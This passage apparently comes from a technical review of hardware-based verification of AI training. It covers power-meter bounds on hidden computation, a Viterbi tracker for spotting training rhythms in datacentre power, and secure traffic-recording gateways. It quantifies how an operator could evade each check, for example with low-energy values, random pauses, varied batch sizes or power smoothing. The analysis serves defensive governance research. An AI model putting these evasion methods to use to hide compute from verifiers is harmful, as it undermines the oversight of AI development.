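The data's location mattered little because the test was a large matrix multiplication, which does many operations for each number it fetches. Work that waits on memory more often would probably show a bigger effect.

Other researchers have found the same sensitivity to values. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) changed only the numbers in the matrices and saw an A100's power vary by up to 67 per cent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that the higher-power case also ran about 4 per cent slower, which makes the difference in energy per operation about 74 per cent. Gregersen, Patel and Choukse also found notable changes in power in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, close to 40 per cent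 according to the Olmo-core paper.

The meter measures only total power, so the verifier has to guess how it divides between $r$ and $F$. Suppose a chip draws 200 watts above its overhead. At 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, it is doing 100 trillion operations a second. At 1 picojoule, it is doing 200 trillion. Both produce the same reading, so even with a perfect meter, the verifier could not calculate the number of operations from the power alone.

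### Deriving the limit

Over a period of length $T$, the meter records the energy

$$E=r_dN_d+r_hN_h+E_0,$$

where $N_d$ is the number of declared operations, $N_h$ is the number of hidden ones, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are their average energy costs, and $E_0$ is the overhead. The verifier knows $E$ and $N_d$. For the costs and the overhead, it knows only a range.

The verifier has to allow for an honest operator whose declared work happens to be expensive. It can therefore raise an alarm only if

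$$E>r_d^{\text{hi}}N_d+E_0^{\text{hi}}.$$

A cheater makes the most of this allowance by running the declared work as cheaply as possible, keeping the overhead low and choosing the cheapest hidden operations. Substituting these into the energy equation gives the most operations that can be hidden without an alarm:

$$N_h\le\frac{(r_d^{\text{hi}}-r_d^{\text{lo}})N_d+(E_0^{\text{hi}}-E_0^{\text{lo}})}{r_h^{\text{lo}}}.$$

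It is convenient to measure hidden work in machines. One machine is the number of operations that the chip could do in the period if it ran the declared number format at its peak rate, $F_{\max}T$. Let $h$ be the declared work in the same unit, so that $h=0.3$ means the declared work takes up 30 per cent of the chip's capacity. Dividing by $F_{\max}T$ turns the limit into a straight line, $sh+b$, with

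$$s=\frac{r_d^{\text{hi}}-r_d^{\text{lo}}}{r_h^{\text{lo}}},\qquad b=\frac{\Delta P_0}{r_h^{\text{lo}}F_{\max}}.$$

Here $s$ is the uncertainty about the energy a declared operation uses, divided by the energy a hidden one uses, and $\Delta P_0$ is the width of the range for overhead power. More declared work lets the cheater hide more energy use, so this limit rises with $h$.

The hidden work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes at least a fraction $h$ of the period, leaving $1-h$. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast as the declared one, at most $(1-h)\gamma$ machines of it will fit. The cheater has to respect both limits, so the bound is

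$$\beta(h)=\min\big[\,sh+b,\;(1-h)\gamma\,\big].$$

At $h=1$ the declared work fills the chip and $\beta$ is zero. At $h=0$ there is plenty of time but very little energy to hide behind. The worst case lies between them, where the two limits are equal:

$$h^*=\frac{\gamma-b}{s+\gamma},\qquad \beta^*=\gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}.$$

The operator decides how much work to declare, so the verifier has to plan for $\beta^*$.

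### Measuring an A100

Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how much energy declared work uses by multiplying matrices in every combination of five number formats, two data locations and six patterns of values. The all-zeros pattern used the least energy. The pattern that used the most alternated between two numbers with exactly opposite bits, which is meant to flip every input bit each time. In fp16, a 16-bit format common in AI, energy use ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Random values and values resembling a real model's used almost as much energy as the alternating pattern, so honest work probably falls near the top of that range.

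The overhead varied with what the chip had just been doing. A cold chip drew 62.9 watts, and one that had just finished heavy work drew 96.2. Lowering the first figure and raising the second by 5 per cent, to allow for measurement error, gave a range 41.2 watts wide.

Hidden work had to be measured differently because a hidden operation adds energy use to a chip that is already on and already using energy for overhead. The researchers filled a 10-second window with a fixed amount of declared work, a varying number of hidden multiplications, and idle time. Each added operation on 8-bit integers (int8) used 0.53 picojoules. They used 0.51, the lower end of the uncertainty range, to avoid underestimating how much a cheater could compute.

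The A100's published peak rates are 312 trillion operations a second in fp16 and 624 trillion in int8, so $\gamma=2$. Putting the numbers together gives

$$s=\frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51}=2.14,\qquad b=\frac{41.2}{0.51\times312}=0.26,$$

$$h^*=\frac{2-0.26}{2.14+2}=0.42,\qquad \beta^*=(1-0.42)\times2=1.16.$$

(The picojoules and the trillions cancel in $b$.) In the worst case, the operator declares enough work to fill 42 per cent of the chip's capacity and spends the remaining 58 per cent of the time on hidden int8 operations, which run twice as fast as fp16. The hidden work can exceed one machine because a machine is defined in fp16 operations.

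The 1.16 figure is pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that the chip reaches its published peak rates. At the rates the researchers' own programs achieved, $\gamma$ falls to 1.25 and the worst case to 0.91. The figure also assumes that one cheater can combine the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, which may be impossible.

Voltage has the opposite effect. The cluster did not let the researchers fix the clock speed, which varied by only about 3 per cent while they measured the declared work. An operator who slowed the clock could probably lower the voltage and do the declared work with less energy than in any of their measurements. If that cut the bottom of the fp16 range by a factor of 1.5, the formula would give 1.28.

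### Cheating runs that matched an honest one

Kimpson, Baker and Graham built pairs of 10-second runs to find out how much of the theoretical room for hidden computation a cheater could use. The honest run multiplied fp16 matrices whose values take more energy to multiply, then idled. The cheating run did the same number of fp16 multiplications with values that take less energy, then used the energy it had saved on hidden int8 multiplications. The verifier accepted a cheating run if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the honest average.

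When the declared work took up 10 per cent of the chip's capacity, the honest runs used 1,291 joules on average and the cheating runs used 1,279, even though the cheating runs included about 35,000 hidden matrix multiplications, or 0.19 machines' worth of work. With 21.6 per cent declared, the hidden work reached 0.41 machines, but the cheating run that used the most energy passed by less than 1 per cent of the honest energy. The formula allows 0.72 machines at that level. The measured figure was lower partly because the programs did not reach the extremes of energy use that the formula assumes. Above about 24 per cent declared work, the cheating run no longer fitted into 10 seconds.

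The worst case for a meter that also knows the declared format is at least 0.41 machines' worth of hidden computation. But those hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. Int8 versions of a real language model's layers measured at least 2.54 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the same energy would have run only about 0.09 machines' worth of computation. The demonstration proves that a meter cannot count operations, but it is weaker evidence that an operator could hide 0.41 machines' worth of useful training.

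The trick also requires the declared work to contain values that take little power to process. A company serving customers has to process whatever they send, but a government that declares its own research jobs has more choice. Running models designed to set many of their numbers to zero is one plausible way to get such values from real work.

### What further checks would add

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by assuming more about the hidden work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham add these facts and assumptions one at a time, so each row of the table includes those in the rows above it. The last column is a simple extrapolation that assumes 100,000 A100s all run hidden computation at the bound continuously.

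| What the verifier adds | Check or assumption | Hidden work not ruled out (machines) | Time for 100,000 chips to hide $10^{26}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the declared number format | Check | 1.16 | 1 month |
| Re-executes the declared work at a known clock speed | Check, but not possible yet | 0.34 | 4 months |
| Limits hidden work to the measured transformer blocks | Assumption about the operator | 0.071 | 17 months |
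| Rules out the overhead of a cold chip | Assumption about the chip's state | 0.059 | 21 months |

Nobody has worked out the bound on hidden computation for a whole cluster. An operator with many chips can choose how to spread the declared work across them, which may leave more room for hidden computation than the single-chip figures suggest. A meter that serves a whole building also measures the power used by cooling and power conversion, which would widen the overhead range.

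Re-execution helps because the verifier runs the declared work on its own chips, with the real data, and measures the energy, so it no longer has to allow for values that take unusually large amounts of energy to process. It must still allow for differences between its hardware and the operator's. Three more A100s agreed with the first to within 2 to 3 per cent, and the researchers assumed a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation. They did not measure the gap between different kinds of chip. If it were 0.2 picojoules, the bound would rise from 0.34 to 0.54.

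The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about hidden work, not from a new measurement of the operator's chip. The researchers ran real text through int8 versions of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in two configurations. The lower-energy configuration used about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. If a verifier assumes that hidden work uses at least this much energy, it can rule out far more of it. The assumption is reasonable for somebody training a language model, since zeros are useless for that. But it depends on two configurations of one layer, and the operator is free to look for useful work that uses less energy.

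The same assumption is useful even without re-execution. If the verifier knows only the declared format and assumes that hidden work uses as much energy as the lower-energy block, the formula gives about 0.40 machines.

Ruling out a cold chip is easier to justify, because the worst case fills the whole period with either declared or hidden work, and a chip that never stops working will not have the overhead of a cold one. This only reduces the bound from 0.071 to 0.059. About 70 per cent of the remaining bound comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so a trusted sensor that measured the overhead directly could roughly halve the bound, to 0.030.

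Kimpson, Baker and Graham also consider a cheater who needs fp16 for the hidden work, because they consider int8 impractical for training a frontier model from scratch. Hidden work then loses its speed advantage and uses more energy. The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.66 with the meter and the declared format, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with re-execution.

### The clock speed

Re-execution is useful only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work. Otherwise, the operator could run it at a lower voltage and use less energy than the verifier's copy. With a voltage effect of 1.5, a job that uses 2.19 picojoules per operation on the verifier's chips might use 1.46 on the operator's. The difference of 0.73 is not much smaller than the 1.09 the verifier started with, so the bound stays close to 1.

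Adding the assumption about transformer blocks would still help, but the formula then gives about 0.30, compared with 0.071 when the clock speed is known. An operator who also lowered the voltage for the hidden work could hide more computation than that.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest three ways to establish the clock speed, and say that none is ready to use. The chip could sign its own clock readings, but that requires the hardware root of trust that an external meter was meant to avoid. The data centre could lock its clocks, but the verifier would have to check that they stayed locked. An antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Once the clock speed was known, the verifier could look up the voltage in the chip's table of voltages and clock speeds. Researchers have picked up magnetic signals from a GPU's power supply, but nobody has shown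 that an antenna could read the clock of a chip whose operator was trying to mislead it.

Until then, every row of the table after the first describes a verifier that does not exist. A verifier with only a power meter, the operator's declarations and its own chips cannot rule out roughly a full machine's worth of hidden work without making assumptions about what the operator would want to hide.

### Does energy always expose a cheater?

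The A100 measurements support Rahman and Tajdari's view that disguising training cannot remove its extra energy use, because each hidden operation added about half a picojoule even when it multiplied zeros. But the verifier sees only the total energy, so the extra is evidence only if the verifier knows what the total should have been.

With the number format fixed, the other three factors in the first table can together change the energy per operation by a factor of about $1.88\times1.04\times1.5=2.9$, almost as much as the threefold difference per token between training and inference. In an extreme case, a meter could not distinguish training at the lowest energy per operation from inference on the same number of tokens at the highest. Real training could not get that low, because its data are not all zeros.

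A more realistic test is an operator who mixes training into customers' requests, so that 13 per cent of the computation is training. Suppose the chip is fully occupied with fp16 work, 87 per cent of it declared. Even if the verifier re-executed the declared work and knew the clock speed, the energy limit on hidden fp16 operations would be about 0.23 machines, so the 0.13 machines of training would go undetected. If hidden training uses at least as much energy per operation as the measured transformer blocks, the limit falls to about 0.07 machines and the meter would detect it. Detection therefore depends more on that assumption than on the quality of the meter.

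These limits apply to total energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham show that if the energy per operation and the overhead can vary freely, a detailed record of power over time gives no more information about the number of operations than the total does. On real chips, these quantities cannot vary so freely, so the detailed record may still help. It may also help with the separate question of what kind of work ran, which Kimpson's signature check addresses.

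### Estimating the size of a training run

Some estimators do well even if power cannot reveal the number of operations. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a research summary posted on LessWrong, used power and memory readings from a small single-board computer to estimate the operations in simulated training runs. It fitted the energy per operation on 14 runs and tested the result on 7 others, repeating this for 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5 per cent, but in 59 per cent of the splits at least one run was off by more than 10 per cent.

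Every run used the same number format and kept the GPU busy at least 80 per cent of the time, and nobody tried to fool the estimator. Under those conditions $r$ hardly changes, so dividing the energy by a fitted constant works. Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe what happens when the operator can choose $r$.

The researcher's follow-up on two V100s did include an adversary. This evader could not tamper with the readings or use more than twice the normal GPU time. Five strategies gave mixed results:

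- Six-second pauses made the monitor record one training run as four smaller ones.
- Very short pauses after every step did not fool it.
- Unusual numbers of attention heads (parallel parts of a language model's layers) and very large batches both produced large errors.
- Capping the GPU's power left the error within the range for honest runs.

The pauses exploited a rule for deciding when a run has ended. A verifier could avoid relying on that rule by adding up all the energy used in a month. Power capping failed, which is mildly reassuring because a cap usually lowers the clock and voltage too. Voltage may therefore give a cheater less room than the estimated factor of 1.5, at least on that older chip. The most accurate estimator, a small neural network, was also the easiest to fool.

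The evader never tried the two changes with the largest effects on the A100. All the V100 runs used fp16, the lowest precision those chips support, and none used values chosen to draw little power. On the A100, an estimator calibrated at the top of the fp16 range would underestimate the number of operations by about half for work at the bottom of it. That is a larger error than the 41 per cent in the worst V100 run, though the bottom of the range would be hard to reach with useful training.

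## Training cycles in a data centre's power draw

A verifier learns little about hidden compute from total energy, but second-to-second changes in power may still reveal what kind of work is running. Training on a large cluster makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in simulation whether a verifier with a single power meter could find that rhythm, and what an operator would have to give up to hide it.

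### Why the whole building pulses

A large training run splits its work over thousands of GPUs. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its own examples, and then all the GPUs must combine their gradients before any can start the next step. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes and may draw little more than idle power while it waits for the gradient exchange. The GPUs work in lockstep, so their power draw dips at the same time.

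*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an H100's power draw as 700 watts when busy and about 100 watts when idle. With power supplies that are 90 per cent efficient, that 600-watt swing becomes 667 watts per GPU at the grid connection, or 67 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs.

Inference has no such shared cycle. Requests arrive at irregular times and have different lengths, and serving software adds and removes them at every decoding step, so the work per step keeps changing. Separate servers also aren't synchronised. The combined power swing of $N$ machines grows as $\sqrt N$ if they run independently and as $N$ if they are synchronised, a hundredfold difference for 10,000 machines. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) confirms that inference does not cause the repeated facility-scale fluctuations that training does.

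A few real recordings show these cycles. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes readings from a production training run, in which most of the fluctuation lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that engineers at Dominion, a utility in Virginia, found a data-centre load cycling at about 0.40 Hz in a year of grid measurements. They had first mistaken the cycling for instability in the grid. But testing a detector requires many recordings of both training and inference at large sites where the workload is known, and operators keep those private.

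Kimpson and colleagues generated synthetic power traces. For the training component, they used the model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which is based on published measurements. In that model, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of each training step, and power falls by about 30 per cent while the chips exchange data. The model may understate the drop, since *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second.

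In the simulated data centre, one training run accounts for 90 per cent of peak power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the honest version, inference replaces the main run. The researchers built their own model of inference power draw and have not checked it against measured traces. But they made it noisy by treating all inference as one server whose fluctuations never average out.

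### Following a line that wanders

A spectrum shows how much of a signal's fluctuation occurs at each frequency, so a steady rhythm appears as a narrow peak, or line. The simplest test looks for a tall peak, but in real training runs the line drifts because steps vary in length. Every step waits for the slowest GPU, so one overheating chip or congested network link slows the whole run, sometimes for hours.

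The better of the two fixed-frequency tests in the study splits the recording into 51-second segments, which gives frequency bins about 0.02 Hz wide. If the rhythm wanders by 0.1 Hz in either direction, its power spreads over about ten bins and no single peak stands out. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this test caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady rhythm, 59 per cent of those with a typical drift of 0.1 Hz, and 23 per cent of those with a typical drift of 0.4 Hz.

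Kimpson and colleagues replaced it with a Viterbi tracker, a method that engineers developed for following a ship's engine noise by sonar and that astronomers use in searches for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. Each frame's spectrum has 23 bins, 0.0625 Hz apart, between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. For bin $k$ in frame $j$, the tracker compares the power $S_{k,j}$ with the median of that frame, $\tilde S_j$:

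$$L_{k,j}=\ln\frac{S_{k,j}}{\tilde S_j}.$$

It then looks for the path through the frames that collects the most contrast, with a penalty of 1 for each bin that the path moves between frames. If $A_j(k)$ is the best total for any path that ends at bin $k$ in frame $j$, then

$$A_j(k)=L_{k,j}+\max_m\big[A_{j-1}(m)-|k-m|\big].$$

The tracker starts with $A_1(k)=L_{k,1}$ and works forward one frame at a time. For each bin, it compares the 23 bins the path could have come from and keeps the best. This takes about 18,500 comparisons and covers all $23^{36}$, or roughly $10^{49}$, possible paths. The score is the highest total in the last frame, divided by 36.

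A line ten times as strong as the median adds $\ln 10=2.3$ per frame. Even if it moves by one bin in every frame, it scores about 1.3, which is above the alarm threshold of about 0.91. Every recording has a best path, but in inference that path only links random fluctuations, and one example scored 0.73.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, and 96 per cent of them when it was 1.5 Hz. A benchmark test given the average spectra of both kinds of traces detected every run, so the tracker has little room for improvement on these data.

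### What the meter has to record

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second erases a rhythm of exactly 1 Hz, since every reading then covers one complete cycle. In the simulation, this averaging cut detection to 32 per cent. The minimum of two readings a second applies only to a meter without a filter against fast fluctuations. With such a filter, the verifier would need about 3.4 readings a second.

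Many installed meters are too slow to capture these cycles well. The built-in rack meters in a 150-megawatt cluster average their readings over one-second intervals, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026). Grid operators' phasor measurement units report 30 or 60 times a second, and Dominion used this kind of equipment to find the 0.40 Hz cycle.

The search band may be a bigger limitation. A run with steps longer than about 3.3 seconds has its main rhythm below 0.3 Hz, and large runs can have steps of up to ten seconds. The verifier could extend the band downwards by using longer frames.

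The tracker might also catch a slow run through its harmonics, the multiples of the main frequency that any abrupt cycle contains. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives the strength of harmonic $h$ in a square wave that is high for a fraction $D$ of each cycle as proportional to $|\sin(h\pi D)|/h$. For $D=0.8$, the second harmonic is 81 per cent as strong as the main frequency, so a run at 0.2 Hz would also have a clear line at 0.4 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues did not test runs outside the band.

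### Eight ways to blur the rhythm

The simulated operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specification, but cannot tamper with the meter. The table gives the largest share of five-minute windows that each strategy hid from the tracker.

| Strategy | What the operator changes | Windows hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pauses | Adds idle time of varying length between steps | 24 |
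| Drift | Lets the pace wander much further than usual | 3 or less |
| Shifted steps | Moves the start of each step but keeps the average pace | 0 |
| Relocation | Moves the pace towards the edge of the search band | 0 |
| Softer edges | Makes power rise and fall gradually | 0 |
| Filled gaps | Raises power during the exchange | 0 |
| Dilution | Reduces the main run's share of the building's power | 0 |
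| Varied work | Changes how much data each step processes | 55, or 73 in a second version |

Random pauses slow training considerably. Training took 159 per cent longer to process the same text at the setting that hid 24 per cent of windows.

The dilution result is less reassuring than it looks because the simulation gives the power freed by shrinking the main run to other training and fine-tuning jobs, not to inference. A small run hidden behind a large volume of customers' requests would be harder to detect, because the inference would add noise across the whole band.

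The operator varies the work by changing how many small batches of data the GPUs process before each weight update. An undisguised run in the study used eight. In the first version of the disguise, about one update in ten used 64 or more, and the average rose to 25. The GPUs never idle, so the operator processes as much text per hour as before, but the model learns less from it.

A large batch gives a more accurate gradient, but with diminishing returns. In a standard model, an update on $B$ small batches makes a fraction

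$$h(B)=\frac{B}{B+B_{\text{noise}}}$$

of the progress that a perfectly accurate gradient would allow, where $B_{\text{noise}}$ measures how noisy the gradients are. The progress per small batch is therefore $1/(B+B_{\text{noise}})$. Kimpson and colleagues measured $B_{\text{noise}}$ at about 14, which gives $1/22$ for an update on 8 small batches and $1/78$ for an update on 64. Each small batch in the larger update contributes only 28 per cent as much.

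They then trained a language model with 30 million parameters under both schedules. The first version of the disguise needed 267 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. The second kept the average at eight small batches and hid 73 per cent of windows, more than the first. It needed 93 per cent more compute, or 81 per cent after they tuned the training settings for both schedules.

An operator who needs 93 per cent more compute to hide from a single meter on the building loses about 48 per cent of the chips' useful output. That is within the range of 28 to 69 per cent that Gargiulo and Kulp measured for disguises against a current probe on a single chip.

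It is uncertain whether the overhead would be as high for a frontier model. If $B_{\text{noise}}$ is much larger than any batch the operator uses, the progress per small batch is close to $1/B_{\text{noise}}$ whatever the batch size, and varying the work adds almost no overhead. Large runs probably don't use batches that far below $B_{\text{noise}}$, because they need big batches to keep many GPUs busy. But an operator could choose to, and a 30-million-parameter model is a poor guide to the overhead at frontier scale.

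### Five-minute windows and whole days

A day contains 288 five-minute windows. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, an honest facility would trigger about three alarms a day. If the windows were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{288}\approx 94\%.$$

A verifier that investigated every flagged window would therefore visit an honest site almost daily, so it needs a separate threshold for the whole run. One option is to count flags, because an honest facility would have ten or more flagged windows on fewer than one day in a thousand. A training run whose disguise hid 73 per cent of its windows would still have about 78 flagged on an average day.

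Kimpson and colleagues preferred a test that the verifier can stop at any time. For each window, they calculate $p$, the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and convert it to

$$e=\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}.$$

For an honest facility, $p$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so $e$ averages exactly 1. Multiplying the $e$ values together is like repeatedly betting everything in a fair game, where the chance of ever reaching 1,000 times the initial stake is at most 1 in 1,000. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Two windows that both score higher than all 5,000 honest examples are enough to trigger it, since each multiplies the product by about 35.

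Over a simulated day, the test raised three false alarms in 2,000 honest runs. Within six hours, it caught every run that used the first version of the disguise. Of the runs that used the second version, it caught 44 per cent within an hour and 87 per cent within a day.

The 87 per cent detection rate is an average over 200 runs, each with a pace the researchers drew at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. An operator who knew the detector would choose a pace that was harder to detect. Between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, the tracker flagged only 1 to 7 per cent of each run's windows. About 80 of the 200 runs would fall in that range, so if all 26 missed runs came from it, roughly a third of the runs there escaped detection. For 25 of the 26, the evidence did not build up on average, so watching for longer would not have helped. The detection rate against a careful operator is therefore probably well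 below 87 per cent, although the model's learning would still suffer.

The false-alarm guarantee also depends on honest windows being independent, but in a real building a single piece of equipment could cause false alarms for weeks.

### Loads that look like training

The tracker detects a steady cycle, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that don't train a model, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrive in regular bursts, and a chip's own power controller switching back and forth. They tested three classifiers that use more features than the tracker does, and each labelled at least 97 per cent of the traces from every load as training.

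Some of these loads occur in practice. The power controller of a real A100 produces a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, inside the search band, whenever the chip's load varies. On a large cluster, this line should fade relative to the training signal because the controllers of separate chips are not synchronised. Large batches of offline inference may be harder to dismiss because they can repeat the same computation and data transfer at regular intervals.

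Gravitational-wave researchers catalogue the frequencies of noise from their own instruments and discard any candidate signal that matches one. A verifier could keep a similar catalogue for each data centre, but an operator who knew the listed frequencies could time its training cycles to match one, and the verifier would discard the training signal.

The tracker is also of little use when some training is legal. It would detect the line from a permitted fine-tuning job as easily as one from a forbidden run, and it could not measure the size of either. It therefore suits a pause on training better than a cap.

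### Smoothing for the grid

Operators have a legitimate reason to remove the rhythm of training from their power draw. Swings of tens of megawatts can excite natural oscillations in generators and transmission lines, and utilities have begun to limit them. Southern Company limits a facility's swings at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 megawatts, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

One method runs dummy calculations during the exchange so that the chip's power never drops. Choukse and colleagues built a program that does this with a slowdown of less than 5 per cent. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar one. On the 150-megawatt cluster, an always-on version reduced performance by less than 3 per cent and removed the visible training pulses from the whole site's power draw.

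That overhead is far below the 93 per cent Kimpson and colleagues measured for varied work. Their version of gap-filling never evaded the tracker, perhaps because a faint ripple still stands out when the simulated meter records little else in that band. Nobody has run the tracker on a real smoothed trace. The pulses might be invisible only at the scale of the published graph, or other equipment in a real building might hide what remains of them.

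Energy storage can flatten the load without dummy work by charging during each dip and discharging when the GPUs compute. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) report in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* that xAI chose Tesla's Megapack batteries for its Colossus cluster. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough storage would erase the signal at the meter. They suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training cycles.

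Moving the meter between the battery and the racks works for batteries that serve a whole building. But NVIDIA now puts energy storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks, so the verifier would have to measure inside every rack. Moving the meter doesn't help against dummy calculations, because they keep the chip's own power draw steady.

Smoothing could count as evidence against an operator that declares only inference. Such an operator has no large training swings to remove, so it would have to explain why it was running dummy calculations. Smoothing by energy storage would need no explanation if the storage came built into every rack.

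### Training without lockstep

Choukse and colleagues urge developers to explore less synchronous training for the sake of the grid. Google DeepMind has explored it because one failed chip can halt a synchronised run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides a cluster into groups of chips called learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates in the background without waiting for the others. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In a simulation of 150,000 chips with frequent failures, 16 learners kept 99 per cent of the cluster's time productive, compared with 88 per cent for a single synchronised group that could continue after losing some chips.

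Within a learner, the chips still work in lockstep, so each learner has its own rhythm. If 16 equal learners shared a building and ran at the same pace but started their steps at random moments, their combined swing would be about a quarter of a synchronised run's. If they ran at different paces, their lines could occupy most of the tracker's 23 bins. The median the tracker uses for comparison would then rise, and no single line would stand out. An operator could arrange this by giving each learner a different amount of work per step.

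Kimpson and colleagues limit their claims to synchronous training, but they also simulated one run with a strongly drifting and slipping rhythm as a stand-in for asynchronous training. Their three classifiers caught between 47 and 100 per cent of its traces. The simulated run had a single rhythm, so it did not represent a group of independent learners. A developer that put each learner in a different data centre would be easier to catch, because the meter at each site would record the full swing in one learner's power draw.

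## Recording cluster traffic and re-running declared work

A verifier can use a current probe or a power meter to learn what a chip's work resembles. Other designs require the operator to account for the work itself. A recorder on the data centre's cables computes a cryptographic hash of everything that passes, and the verifier keeps the hashes so that the operator cannot rewrite the record afterwards. Later the verifier picks a few hashes, and the operator must produce the data behind each one and show that the declared work generates it.

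Disguising training as inference does not help against this kind of check, because the check re-runs the declared work and compares the results with the recorded traffic instead of judging what the workload looks like. However, it covers only traffic that passes through the recorder.

### A recorder on the outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published at Oxford, places a recorder, called a secure gateway, on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Naci Cankaya, the lead author, has since made the gateway part of a larger system in a working paper for MIRI.

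The cluster's outside link is the cheapest place to record. Even 100,000 GPUs serving customers at full speed would send about 200 million tokens a second, or 40 gigabytes with a generous allowance for packaging. Cankaya notes in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a single commercial network card can process more than twice as much. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the upfront cost of taps on this link below 0.01 per cent of the data centre's. Links inside the cluster carry much more traffic. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap there would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so a verifier could keep only random samples.

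The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups. It also overwrites the header fields in every packet whose values are arbitrary and could not be checked later, because a server could use them to send hidden messages. For example, a server could send one secret bit per connection by choosing port 5000 or port 5001. The gateway holds the packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information. The verifier and the operator each note when a hash arrives. The recorder sends no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could carry a message.

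The operator has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. The Oxford estimate for 100,000 GPUs is at most 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that much would take about €22.5 million of hard drives, under 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

The hashes keep customers' data secret only if each one covers enough of it. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and recover the customers' answers by matching hashes. Hashing about 100 packets together prevents this.

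### Glass in place of a trusted chip

The operator may fear that a recorder built by the verifier leaks customers' data along with the hashes, while the verifier may fear that one built by the operator produces false hashes. A jointly approved chip would solve this, but Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, considers that close to impossible for rival states. Researchers have hidden a backdoor in a chip by changing only the doping of its transistors, which leaves the circuit layout intact. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits.

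Cankaya's alternative relies on optical splitters. The simplest kind consists of two glass fibres fused together, so that part of the light in one passes into the other. It contains no transistors or software, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. The verifier's hash processor receives the traffic and sends out hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the operator a copy of this output, which the operator compares with hashes it computes from its own record of the traffic. If they match, the processor has sent no extra data.

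The processor could still hide a message in the colour or timing of the light. The operator therefore places its own device on the fibre to convert the light to an electrical signal and send it out again on a regular schedule. This device could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the verifier's processor.

Some header fields have to be unpredictable, or attackers could hijack connections. Neither side can be allowed to choose them, since it could use them to send messages. The two sides instead generate each value together. The operator picks a random number $a$ and the verifier picks $b$. Each first sends a hash of its number, and only then do they reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit:

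$$r=a\oplus b.$$

Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's. If at least one side chose its number at random, $r$ is random too. Both sides can then check that the gateway used $r$.

So the claim that verification needs no mutually trusted chips holds only in a limited sense. Each side still needs a processor it trusts, and both have to trust the glass, the cabling and the guards on the building. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the cables, everyone who enters, and any radio or acoustic emissions, as well as random inspections of the hardware. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about shared devices. They suggest simple open-source designs that both sides vet, with scans of every device and a full teardown of a random few. That would be hard for the computers that analyse the evidence, which are much more complex than the recorders.

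Nobody has built the gateway yet. The Oxford team simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the traffic rate it estimated. Other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that work at 100 gigabits a second, but those require trusting whoever runs them. Cankaya also lists as unsolved how a device should raise the alarm when the two sides' processors disagree in a cross-check and either side might want to suppress the alarm.

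### One check from start to finish

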